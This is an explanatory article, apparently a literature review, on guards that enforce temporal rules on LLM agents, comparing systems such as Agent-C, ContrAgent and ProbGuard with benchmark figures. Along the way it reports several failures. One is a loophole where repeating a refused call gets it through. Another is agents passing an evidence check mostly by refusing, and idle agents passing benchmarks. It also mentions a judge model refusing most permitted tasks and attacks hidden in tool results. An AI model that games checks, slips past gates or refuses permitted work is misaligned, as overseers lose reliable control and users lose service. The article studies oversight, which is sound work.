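The benchmark has twelve task templates, such as "process every item in a list, then combine the results", at five levels of difficulty. The tools have neutral names like `tool_a` and do integer arithmetic, so a model can't rely on what it already knows. For each task, a program works out one correct sequence of calls and derives the rules from it. Each of the seven models did 360 runs in each of three settings:

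- **No enforcement:** AgentLTL only scores the finished run.
- **Block-and-warn:** the gate refuses an offending call and warns the agent. If the agent's very next call is identical, the gate lets it through.
- **Soft-block:** the gate refuses the call every time, and stops the run after three violations of the same rule.

Block-and-warn does not guarantee that a rule is followed, even if the rule has bad prefixes. An assistant could email a card number by making the same call twice in a row. The models repeated the refused call in only about 2% of enforcement events.

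| Model | Compliance: none | Block-and-warn | Soft-block | Correct answers: none | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 33% | 30% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 51% | 91% | 50% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43% | 40% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 56% | 79% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 99% | 84% | 91% |
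| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94% | 71% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 83% | 77% | 60% |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models. Soft-block gave the lowest compliance for three models (Qwen3-Next-80B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6), although the paper's text gives the number as four. It gave the highest compliance for Qwen3.5-397B.

Soft-block lowered the share of correct answers for all seven models. Block-and-warn lowered it for five, and the average rose by two percentage points only because the other two, Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, improved so much.

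A gate that stops a run can lower compliance, because every requirement not yet met when the run stops counts as failed. Under soft-block, the share of branching rules that DeepSeek-V4-Flash satisfied fell from 65% to 21%. The gate blocks the forbidden branch, so most of this drop presumably comes from runs that were stopped before they reached the required branch.

The rules are also stricter than the tasks require. Without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94% of the tasks correctly but completed the whole prescribed sequence in order in only 15% of runs. It evidently reached the answer in other ways, and it got fewer answers right when a gate forced it back to the prescribed sequence. That loss may be acceptable for a refund policy, but it probably isn't for a procedure that only describes one way of doing the work.

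Elkoussy and Perez also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 examples, rewarding it for its compliance score, for correct answers and for staying close to the correct sequence. Its compliance score on the benchmark rose from 0.562 to 0.775, and its share of correct answers rose from 13% to 57%. The score covers the rules that the gate has to defer, so training can make an agent more likely to carry out required calls, but it can't guarantee those calls.

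Another of their experiments shows how an agent can satisfy a rule by doing less. The rule requires every file or function named in an answer to appear in something the agent has read, and a program can check this when the agent submits the answer. An answer that names nothing passes automatically. When Elkoussy and Perez told the models to refuse unless they had evidence, 92% of Qwen3.5-397B's passing answers were refusals.

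### Other guards and the rules they accept

AgentSpec, by Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun, applies rules to single steps. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which checks calls while the model is still writing them. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a policy language called Dogwood for conditions on earlier events. ContrAgent, a monitor by Xiao and colleagues, reminds an agent at the end of a session of calls it has not made. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that checks an agent's plan before the run begins.

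| Guard | Temporal rules it accepts | When it checks | What happens if a required call is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Conditions on the current step and its context | When a trigger event occurs | Nothing, unless another event triggers a rule |
| Agent-C | Earlier calls, later calls, sequences | While the model generates a call, and at the end | The run ends with an error |
| Dogwood | What must already have happened, with time limits | At each request | The rules look only backwards |
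| ContrAgent | LTL on finite traces, with counters | Before each call, and at the end | The agent gets a reminder, then the rule fails |
| CaMeLoT | Rules about all paths through a plan | Before the first call | The plan is sent back for repair |

### Agent-C: asking a solver whether compliance is still possible

Agent-C's rule language has five temporal predicates. Each can also include conditions on the calls' arguments, such as "the same file":

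| Predicate | Example from the shop | Kind of property |
|---|---|---|
| Forall | Every `refund` is below 200 pounds | Safety |
| Before | Every `refund` has an earlier `verify` | Safety |
| After | Every `refund` has a later `notify` | Liveness |
| Exists | There is a `notify` at some point | Liveness |
| Seq | There is a `verify` and later a `notify` | Liveness |

Before means something different here than it does in AgentLTL. Here it applies only if the assistant issues a refund, so it expresses R1 and is a safety property.

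Rules can also refer to earlier results and to data held by the tools. In one of Kamath and colleagues' examples, an agent may look up an order only if an earlier call has identified the customer and the order belongs to that customer. A rule that checked only the names of the calls would let an identified customer look up someone else's order.

To check a proposed call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and passes the trace and the rules to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold. The solver looks for a finite continuation that satisfies every rule. If none exists, the call would complete a bad prefix, so Agent-C discards the call. It also discards the call if the solver gives no answer within two minutes.

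The solver checks all the rules together, so it can detect conflicts between them. One department's rule requires a notice after a card number is emailed and the other's forbids that notice, so the solver can reject `email_card` before it takes effect.

If Agent-C can access a model's token probabilities, it can discard part of a call, such as one argument, and have the model rewrite only that part. With commercial models, it usually has to request a whole new call. Qwen3-8B, a small model, completed 42% of retail tasks in compliance with the policy when Agent-C had it rewrite parts of calls, and 37% when Agent-C requested whole new calls.

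When the model writes a message instead of a call, Agent-C uses the solver to check whether the run may end there. If a required call is still missing, Agent-C ends the run with an error and doesn't deliver the message. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run with a normal ending complies with the rules, but the theorem doesn't cover runs that end with an error. Agent-C therefore guarantees that a run that breaks R2 won't end normally, but not that every run will satisfy R2.

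Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. They compared it with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, which uses a second language model to judge each call. These are the results for Qwen3-32B, where *conformance* is the share of runs that followed the policy and *utility* the share that followed it and also completed the task:

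| Guard | Retail: conformance | Retail: utility | Airline: conformance | Airline: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 26% | 35% | 17% |
| DynaGuard | 77% | 10% | 69% | 17% |
| AgentSpec | 84% | 37% | 79% | 39% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53% | 100% | 36% |

Agent-C's perfect conformance isn't very surprising, because the guard enforces a formal version of the same policy that the measure uses. The utility figures are more informative because they show that refusing calls can help an agent complete tasks, probably by steering it back to a step it had skipped. The gain over AgentSpec isn't uniform, since AgentSpec did slightly better on the airline tasks with this model.

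The team also wrote 34 tasks in which a user tries to get the agent to break the policy. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful action in 29% of the retail cases and 12% of the airline cases, but with Agent-C it never did. On the ordinary tasks, the model's utility rose from 66.1% to 69.3% with Agent-C, according to the conference abstract of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. The preprint's abstract gives higher figures, but the conference figures match the preprint's tables when the results are weighted by the number of tasks.

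Protection takes time. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task lasted 480 seconds on average under Agent-C, 409 under AgentSpec and 333 without a guard.

### AgentSpec: rules that fire at one step

An AgentSpec rule consists of a trigger event, conditions to test, and an action to take, such as refusing the call. This suits rules like "never delete a file outside this folder", where the violation is visible in the call itself. For a rule about order, the conditions need a record of earlier events. A missing notice is even harder to detect, because there is no `notify` event to trigger the rule.

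In Kamath and colleagues' tests, agents guarded by AgentSpec sometimes acted before authenticating the customer, and AgentSpec failed to enforce some restrictions on cancelling flights. These results partly reflect how Kamath and colleagues translated the policies into AgentSpec's language. With Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec still more than doubled conformance on both sets of ordinary tasks.

### Rules that only look back

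TemporalGuard, another guard for agents, uses a past-time logic, according to Nikolaou and colleagues, who compare it with their own system. Such a logic replaces "eventually" and "always from now on" with operators such as "at some earlier point" and "ever since". In this logic, R1 becomes "at every `refund`, there has been an earlier `verify`".

A rule that requires a past-time formula to be true at every call is a safety property. Whether the formula is true depends only on the calls so far, so the first call at which it is false completes a bad prefix. The gate can therefore enforce any rule an owner writes in this form.

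Dogwood's rules have this form. In AWS's example, an agent may sell shares only if a matching approval came within the previous hour. The policy engine records the relevant events and tests the condition at each request.

Some rules about notices can be written as checks on the calls so far. The completion gate for R2 becomes "at every `finish`, if there was a `refund`, there has been a `notify` since the last one". R3 becomes "at every call, if there was a `refund` three calls ago, there has been a `notify` since then, including the present call". R2 itself can't be written this way because it sets no deadline for the notice.

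### ContrAgent: contracts with an assumption and a guarantee

Each ContrAgent rule is a contract made up of an *assumption* and a *guarantee*. The assumption states what the agent's environment must provide, such as valid authorisation data, and the guarantee states what the agent must then do. Both are formulas of LTL on finite traces and can include counts and amounts, such as "at most two transfers". If the environment permanently breaks the assumption, the agent no longer has to meet the guarantee.

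ContrAgent uses the four verdicts of RV-LTL and blocks a call only if a violation is permanent. If a contract requires a specific call immediately after an event, ContrAgent notifies the agent and blocks everything else. It can also withhold a tool result that violates an assumption, but this doesn't undo what the tool has already done.

ContrAgent uses formula progression, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that it can report a violation later than the first bad prefix. ContrAgent also checks each contract separately during the run, so it would allow `email_card` under the two departments' rules. Before a run, it tests whether all the contracts can hold together, but these two would pass because both can hold as long as the assistant never emails a card number. The conflict would appear only when the guard refused the notice or the session ended without a notice.

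The main live test used SOPBench, which checks whether agents follow operating procedures in seven areas such as banking and healthcare. Some tasks are permitted by the procedure and others are forbidden. With the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, the averages were as follows:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks prevented |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
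| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The second model prevented as many forbidden tasks as ContrAgent, but only by refusing most of the permitted ones. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, putting the procedure in the prompt prevented only 45% of forbidden tasks. ContrAgent still prevented 98%, though the share of permitted tasks completed fell to 68%.

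Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 SOPBench runs known to be unsafe, and the contracts flagged about 75% of them. Almost all the misses came from gaps in the contracts rather than misread events. For every model, at least 74% of the violations caught concerned values and thresholds, such as an amount above a limit. Much of the benefit in this benchmark therefore comes from fairly simple checks, even though the framework that runs them is temporal.

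Another replay tested attacks that hide instructions in tool results. Contracts written without knowledge of the attacks reduced their success rate across 22 models from 18.0% to 5.3%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved no harmful tool call. For example, some only distracted the agent or changed its written reply. A replay can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal.

Checking finished runs revealed violations that a test of the outcome alone had missed. On τ²-bench, another customer service benchmark, Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the area, but it completed no task all four times without breaking a rule. The main cause was a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which 97% to 99% of its successful runs broke. Without that rule, the share of tasks completed in all four attempts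 with no violations rose to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three areas. How serious the original result is depends on how much the owner cares about that rule.

### Checking the plan instead of the run

CaMeLoT can reject a plan that omits a required notice before the assistant makes any call. It builds on CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system in which the language model first writes its whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. CaMeLoT turns this program into a finite-state machine, and a model checker examines every path through it. If some path contains a `refund` with no later `notify`, the plan breaks R2. The model checker returns that path as a counterexample, and the language model can then try to repair the plan.

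R2 still has no bad prefix, but a fixed program allows only some of the possible continuations.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeLoT on an agent that handles security alerts. They wrote seven rules and one faulty plan for each, including a plan that opened an incident ticket and never resolved or escalated it. CaMeLoT rejected all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL, which checks each call separately, rejected one. In four further tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote faulty plans in response to misleading requests, and CaMeLoT rejected those too. The team designed these small tests to show what CaMeL misses, so they establish that the method works but not how often it would help.

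The plan also has to contain the facts that a policy depends on. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for tools with side effects. Most of the others depend on information that exists only during the run, such as who can read a file at that moment. CaMeLoT also allows for any number of repetitions of a loop, so it may reject a plan that would in fact comply.

A plan that passes a check can still fail during the run. Many agents have no such plan, because they choose each call after reading the result of the last one.

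## What does an overseer lose when liveness checks wait until the end?

An overseer who checks liveness rules only on the finished trace loses the chance to intervene while it would still help. The check gives the right verdict, but by then the assistant has stopped and its actions have taken effect. If the service never stops, there is no verdict at all. Predicting violations can let the overseer act earlier, but some predictions will be wrong.

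### What the usual combination promises

Guards such as AgentLTL combine a gate during the run with a deferred check afterwards. If the gate sees every call and recognises every bad prefix, the overseer can count on this much:

- During the run, the calls that have taken effect never form a bad prefix for a rule that the gate enforces.
- After the run, every remaining rule gets a verdict of true or false.

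For the remaining rules, the combination guarantees the overseer only a report, which may show that the assistant broke them all. It doesn't guarantee that the run will end, or that anyone will read the report soon after it does.

### One hour in the shop

Suppose the shop's assistant makes one call a minute. The refund tool pays out immediately, and nobody can reverse the payment. A call to `finish` ends the run, and a program checks the logs of finished runs every hour on the hour. R2 (a `notify` eventually follows every `refund`) is one of the deferred rules.

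The shop also has records of 1,000 earlier runs of similar length, each with one refund. In 940 of them the notice came within five calls of the refund, in 40 it took six to ten calls, and in 5 it took longer. In the other 15 it never came. So the notice never came in a quarter of the 60 runs that still lacked it after five calls, and in three quarters of the 20 that still lacked it after ten.

Today the assistant issues a refund on its second call, makes 40 more calls and never sends the notice:

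| Time | What happens | Chance that no notice will come | Verdict on R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | `verify` | – | Undecided |
| 10:01 | `refund`, and the money leaves the account | 1.5% | Undecided |
| 10:06 | Fifth call since the refund | 25% | Undecided |
| 10:11 | Tenth call since the refund | 75% | Undecided |
| 10:41 | Fortieth call since the refund, `finish` | 100% | False |
| 11:00 | The deferred check runs | 100% | False, and the overseer is told |

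The breach was likely by 10:11 and certain at 10:41, but nobody heard of it until 11:00. The gate correctly allowed the first 41 calls, because a notice could still have followed each of them.

A reminder at 10:11 might have led the assistant to comply. By 11:00 the run has permanently broken R2, though a member of staff can still write to the customer. How much the delay matters depends on the rule. A customer who hears about a refund an hour late has lost little. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security agent that must resolve an incident ticket or escalate it to the response team before it finishes. If that agent forgets the ticket, an intruder may have the whole hour to work in. They also point out that when a check fails partway through a run, the owner has paid for every model call up to that point. With a deferred check, the owner has paid for the entire run.

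### Services that never end and agents that never act

A support agent that runs continuously has no finished trace to check. The shop could cut its log at midnight and check each day separately, but then a refund at 23:58 with a notice at 00:03 would count as a breach. The agent would have most of the day to send notice of a morning refund, but only minutes for one made just before midnight. Checking each complaint when it closes avoids this problem, but a complaint that the agent never closes still gets no verdict.

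An agent that does nothing also passes every online check, because the empty prefix is not bad for any rule that some run can satisfy. An assistant that gets stuck after a refund and calls `verify` forever passes too. An idle assistant satisfies R2 even when the run is over, because it never issued a refund. The deferred check catches the idle assistant under R4 (a `notify` at some point, and never `email_card`), which requires a notice in every run.

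An agent that does nothing can even pass tests of whether the task was done. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that returns immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. In some tasks the agent should refuse the customer's request, for example because a ticket is non-refundable. The benchmark mainly checks the final state of the database, which should be unchanged in these tasks, so an idle agent can pass. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a slightly lower figure for retail, 5 tasks out of 115.

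Controls can also stall an agent that is trying to work. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopSkill*, describe a control system for coding agents in which one central program decides whether work may move to its next stage. It requires the patch, the report and the review to carry matching identifiers, and rejects anything doubtful. The team gave each run 30 minutes to repair a real software fault:

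| Set-up | Correct patches | Runs scored |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding agent | 14 | 20 |
| Agent with an independent reviewer | 11 | 19 |
| LoopSkill | 7 | 19 |

None of the 19 LoopSkill runs reached the final stage, not even the seven with a correct patch. An overseer who counted only forbidden transitions would have seen no sign of a problem. Zhao and colleagues therefore measure completed runs separately from both safety and whether the patch works. The study is small and exploratory, and the researchers cut the planned 140 runs to 60 after seeing interim results. Some runs might have finished with more time.

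### When stopping does the damage

Stopping an agent when something goes wrong can break another rule. Suppose the assistant tries to call `email_card` at 10:02, a minute after the refund. If a gate refuses only that call, it prevents the leak and the assistant can still send the notice. Ending the run also prevents the leak, but the assistant can then no longer send the notice, which breaks R2.

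The damage can go beyond a missing notice. Elkoussy and Perez warn that ending a run in the middle of a transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state. For example, the assistant may have cancelled an order in the shop's records but not yet told the warehouse, which then ships the goods. They think the right response depends on the use, and may be to block, warn, undo earlier steps or call a person. Their experiments could not measure this harm, because the tools only did arithmetic and a stopped run left nothing to clean up. The poor results of AgentLTL's soft-block setting, which ends runs after repeated violations, therefore don't include this harm.

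Refusing a single call is gentler but can still do harm. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a refusal can leave an agent stranded, especially if its earlier actions have already put it in a position it can't recover from.

### The case for waiting

A deferred check never interrupts a run that would have complied. Five of the shop's earlier runs sent their notice more than ten calls after the refund. A check at the end passes all five, but any rule that intervened at the tenth call after the refund would have interrupted them.

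The finished trace is also better evidence. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) built an auditing system called TRAC, in which a language model only labels what happened at each step. A program then applies formula progression, rewriting the LTL rule after each label. On logs from three simulated settings (truck deliveries, a cooking game and science experiments), TRAC with a small labelling model found violations more reliably than the largest language models did when they judged the logs on their own.

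A separate test explains part of the difference. Models had to say whether a finished trace contained event A and, later, event B. Smaller models began to make mistakes when the two events were about ten steps apart, and they did little better than guessing over longer gaps. The strongest models handled gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but they also did worse when the formula was more complex. The models named in the paper date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Still, an overseer has little reason to ask a language model whether a notice came 40 calls after a refund, because a short program can check this without error.

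TRAC's weak point is the labelling. The models labelled 77% to 79% of facts correctly in the truck setting and 87% to 99% in the other two settings. A log of tool calls largely avoids this problem, because it already records each call by name.

Deferred verdicts can also improve later runs. When Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model with a reward based partly on its compliance score, which includes the deferred rules, its average number of tool calls per task fell from 50.5 to 9.1 and its accuracy rose. Before training, it had often cycled through the tools without making progress. A gate can't detect this kind of stalling, but training on verdicts from finished runs reduced it.

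### Learning when a run is likely to go wrong

An overseer can keep the exact liveness check at the end and also estimate, during the run, how likely a violation is.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, estimate this with a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. Their example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard works as follows:

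1. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is a state.
2. The software records some runs and counts how often each state follows each other state. If the stove came on in 31 of the 184 steps that began with the robot in the kitchen and the stove off, the estimate is about 17%. A small correction keeps possible but unseen steps from getting a probability of zero.
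3. During a new run, the software computes the probability that the chain, starting from the current state, never reaches an unsafe state.
4. If this probability is below a threshold θ, the software intervenes. With θ = 0.9, an estimate of 0.86 triggers a warning.

For a rule with a deadline, a countdown becomes part of the state, and running out of time counts as reaching an unsafe state.

Wang and colleagues tested the method in seven simulated driving scenarios, learning each chain from 30 runs. The car's software was a conventional driving system, not a language model. ProbGuard gave a warning before every violation, but how early it did so depended on the threshold:

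| Threshold θ | Shortest average warning | Longest average warning | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 seconds | 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 seconds | 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 seconds | 38.66 seconds | 100% |

At the lowest threshold, the overseer got less than a second's warning in three of the seven scenarios. At the highest, the warnings came much earlier, but every safe run also set off an alarm, so the overseer couldn't use alarms to tell safe runs from unsafe ones.

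They also tested household tasks with the language model GPT-4o-mini, in simulation. ProbGuard either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt:

| Response | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41% | 59% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29% | 49% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21% | 41% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5% | 20% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 3% | 10% |
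| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14% | 48% |

Under the strictest stopping rule, at least 86% of runs ended with neither harm nor a finished task. Warnings to the agent preserved most of the completed tasks and still prevented about two thirds of the unsafe runs.

The samples were small. Wang and colleagues calculate that the driving chains need between 185 and 1,016 runs each for a formal guarantee that an estimate is within 0.1 of the true value with 95% confidence. The household chains need at least 530 runs for the stronger guarantee calculated for them.

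TRAC has a predictive version that needs no learned chain. At each step, it has the agent's model generate several possible continuations, three steps long, and counts how many break a rule. If the share is too high, TRAC either draws five new outputs and chooses the one with the fewest predicted violations, reminds the model of the rule, or hands the step to a copy of the model that is told only to follow the rules. Alamdari and colleagues ran each method 40 times in each setting. For every combination of model and setting, at least one of these three interventions lowered the rate of violations, and the agents did about as well at their tasks as before.

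### Neither method was tested on open-ended eventualities

ProbGuard's tests covered prohibitions, such as "never collide", and responses with a deadline, such as stopping within ten seconds of a yellow light. The rules listed for TRAC's predictive tests require a particular order, a condition that holds at every step, or something that happens at the next step. All of these are safety rules. TRAC's experiments with "eventually" had language models judge finished traces, so they didn't involve prediction.

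Applying either method to R2 would take more than a new formula. TRAC looks for continuations in which the three-valued verdict becomes "violated". R2 never gets that verdict during a run, so TRAC would always predict zero risk.

A Markov chain can miss a pattern in the shop's records, where a notice becomes less likely as more calls pass without one. Suppose the chain has a single state for "refund without a notice", and that 4% of the calls made in this state are `notify`, 1% are `finish` and the rest change nothing. The chance that a notice comes before the end is then 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, and it is still 80% after forty calls without one. To reproduce the pattern, the states would have to include the number of calls since the refund. If the service never ends and a `notify` is always possible, a finite chain puts the probability of an eventual notice at 100%, so no warning would ever come.

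### A prediction is not a witness

A bad prefix proves a violation. Anyone with the log and the rule can confirm that no continuation complies. A prediction also depends on a model of the agent, and even with a perfect model, an overseer can conclude only that most continuations fail. At 10:11, for example, the shop's assistant could still have sent the notice.

An overseer who acts on predictions therefore has to accept errors. An alarm set for five calls after the refund would have gone off in 60 of the shop's 1,000 earlier runs, 45 of which went on to comply. Set for ten calls, it would have gone off in 20 and been wrong in 5. Either alarm would have caught all 15 real breaches, but both would miss a breach in a run that ended three calls after the refund. Once the alarm leads to action, the overseer can't easily tell whether it was right, because an assistant that sends the notice after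 a reminder might have sent it anyway.

Error rates like these come from runs in which nobody intervened. Ray proves that such records can't settle how well a gate will perform once its blocking changes what the agent does next. The proof compares two agents that each propose two actions:

- With no gate, the first action is a violation with probability *q* and the second is always harmless. This is true of both agents, so their logs look the same.
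- If a gate blocks the first action, agent A's second action is still harmless, but agent B's is a violation with probability *p*.

The gate relies on a judge that gives every action the same score, so the scores don't distinguish violations from harmless actions. To rule out every violation, the gate must block the first action of both agents. With A it can then allow the second action, so it blocks 1 − *q* harmless actions on average. With B it must block the second action too, which raises the average to (1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*). If *q* is 0.1 and *p* is 0.5, the averages are 0.9 for A and 1.4 for B. The logs and scores are identical for both agents, so no analysis of them can show which average applies.

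The shop's assistant might similarly come to wait for reminders, or respond to one by issuing the refund again. The shop would therefore have to measure the alarm's errors again with the alarm switched on. ProbGuard's household results are more informative here than its false-alarm rates, because they come from runs in which the monitor intervened.

### What each remedy guarantees

A person can judge things that no rule covers, such as whether a customer already knows about the refund. But something must prompt the person, and in practice that is a deadline, a refused `finish` or a prediction. The assistant may have to wait for the person's answer, which can be wrong. Ray extends the theory of gates to human decisions, but only for people who always choose a safe action.

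Another remedy is to look for the missing notice before the run starts. CaMeLoT does this by checking every path through the agent's plan. Soteria does the same, and its agent can also consult the plan for another way forward when a monitor refuses a call. On 207 tasks with four language models, He and colleagues report no violations of the specified rules and a success rate 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative. However, the agent can still depart from the plan, and if it leaves out the notice, the shop again finds out only at the end.

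The last column of the table shows when each remedy would have acted in the run that began at 10:00, assuming a deadline of ten calls and an alarm that goes off once a breach is more likely than not.

| Remedy | What it guarantees | What it costs | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred check alone | A correct verdict, if the run ends | The breach has already happened | 11:00 |
| Deadline | No other call takes effect once the notice is due | Blocks slow runs that would have complied, and the notice may still not come | 10:11 |
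| Completion gate | No run ends through `finish` without the notice | Acts late, and not at all if the agent crashes or never finishes | 10:41 |
| Buffering | No refund goes out without its notice | Works only if the refund can wait, and the customer waits too | 10:01 |
| Prediction | Nothing for any single run | False alarms, missed breaches, and new measurements once it is switched on | By 10:11 |
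| Human escalation | A person hears of the problem, if something triggers the call | Staff time, delay and human error | When triggered |
| Checking the plan | Every run that follows the plan sends the notice | Needs a plan made in advance, and an agent that keeps to it | Before 10:00 |
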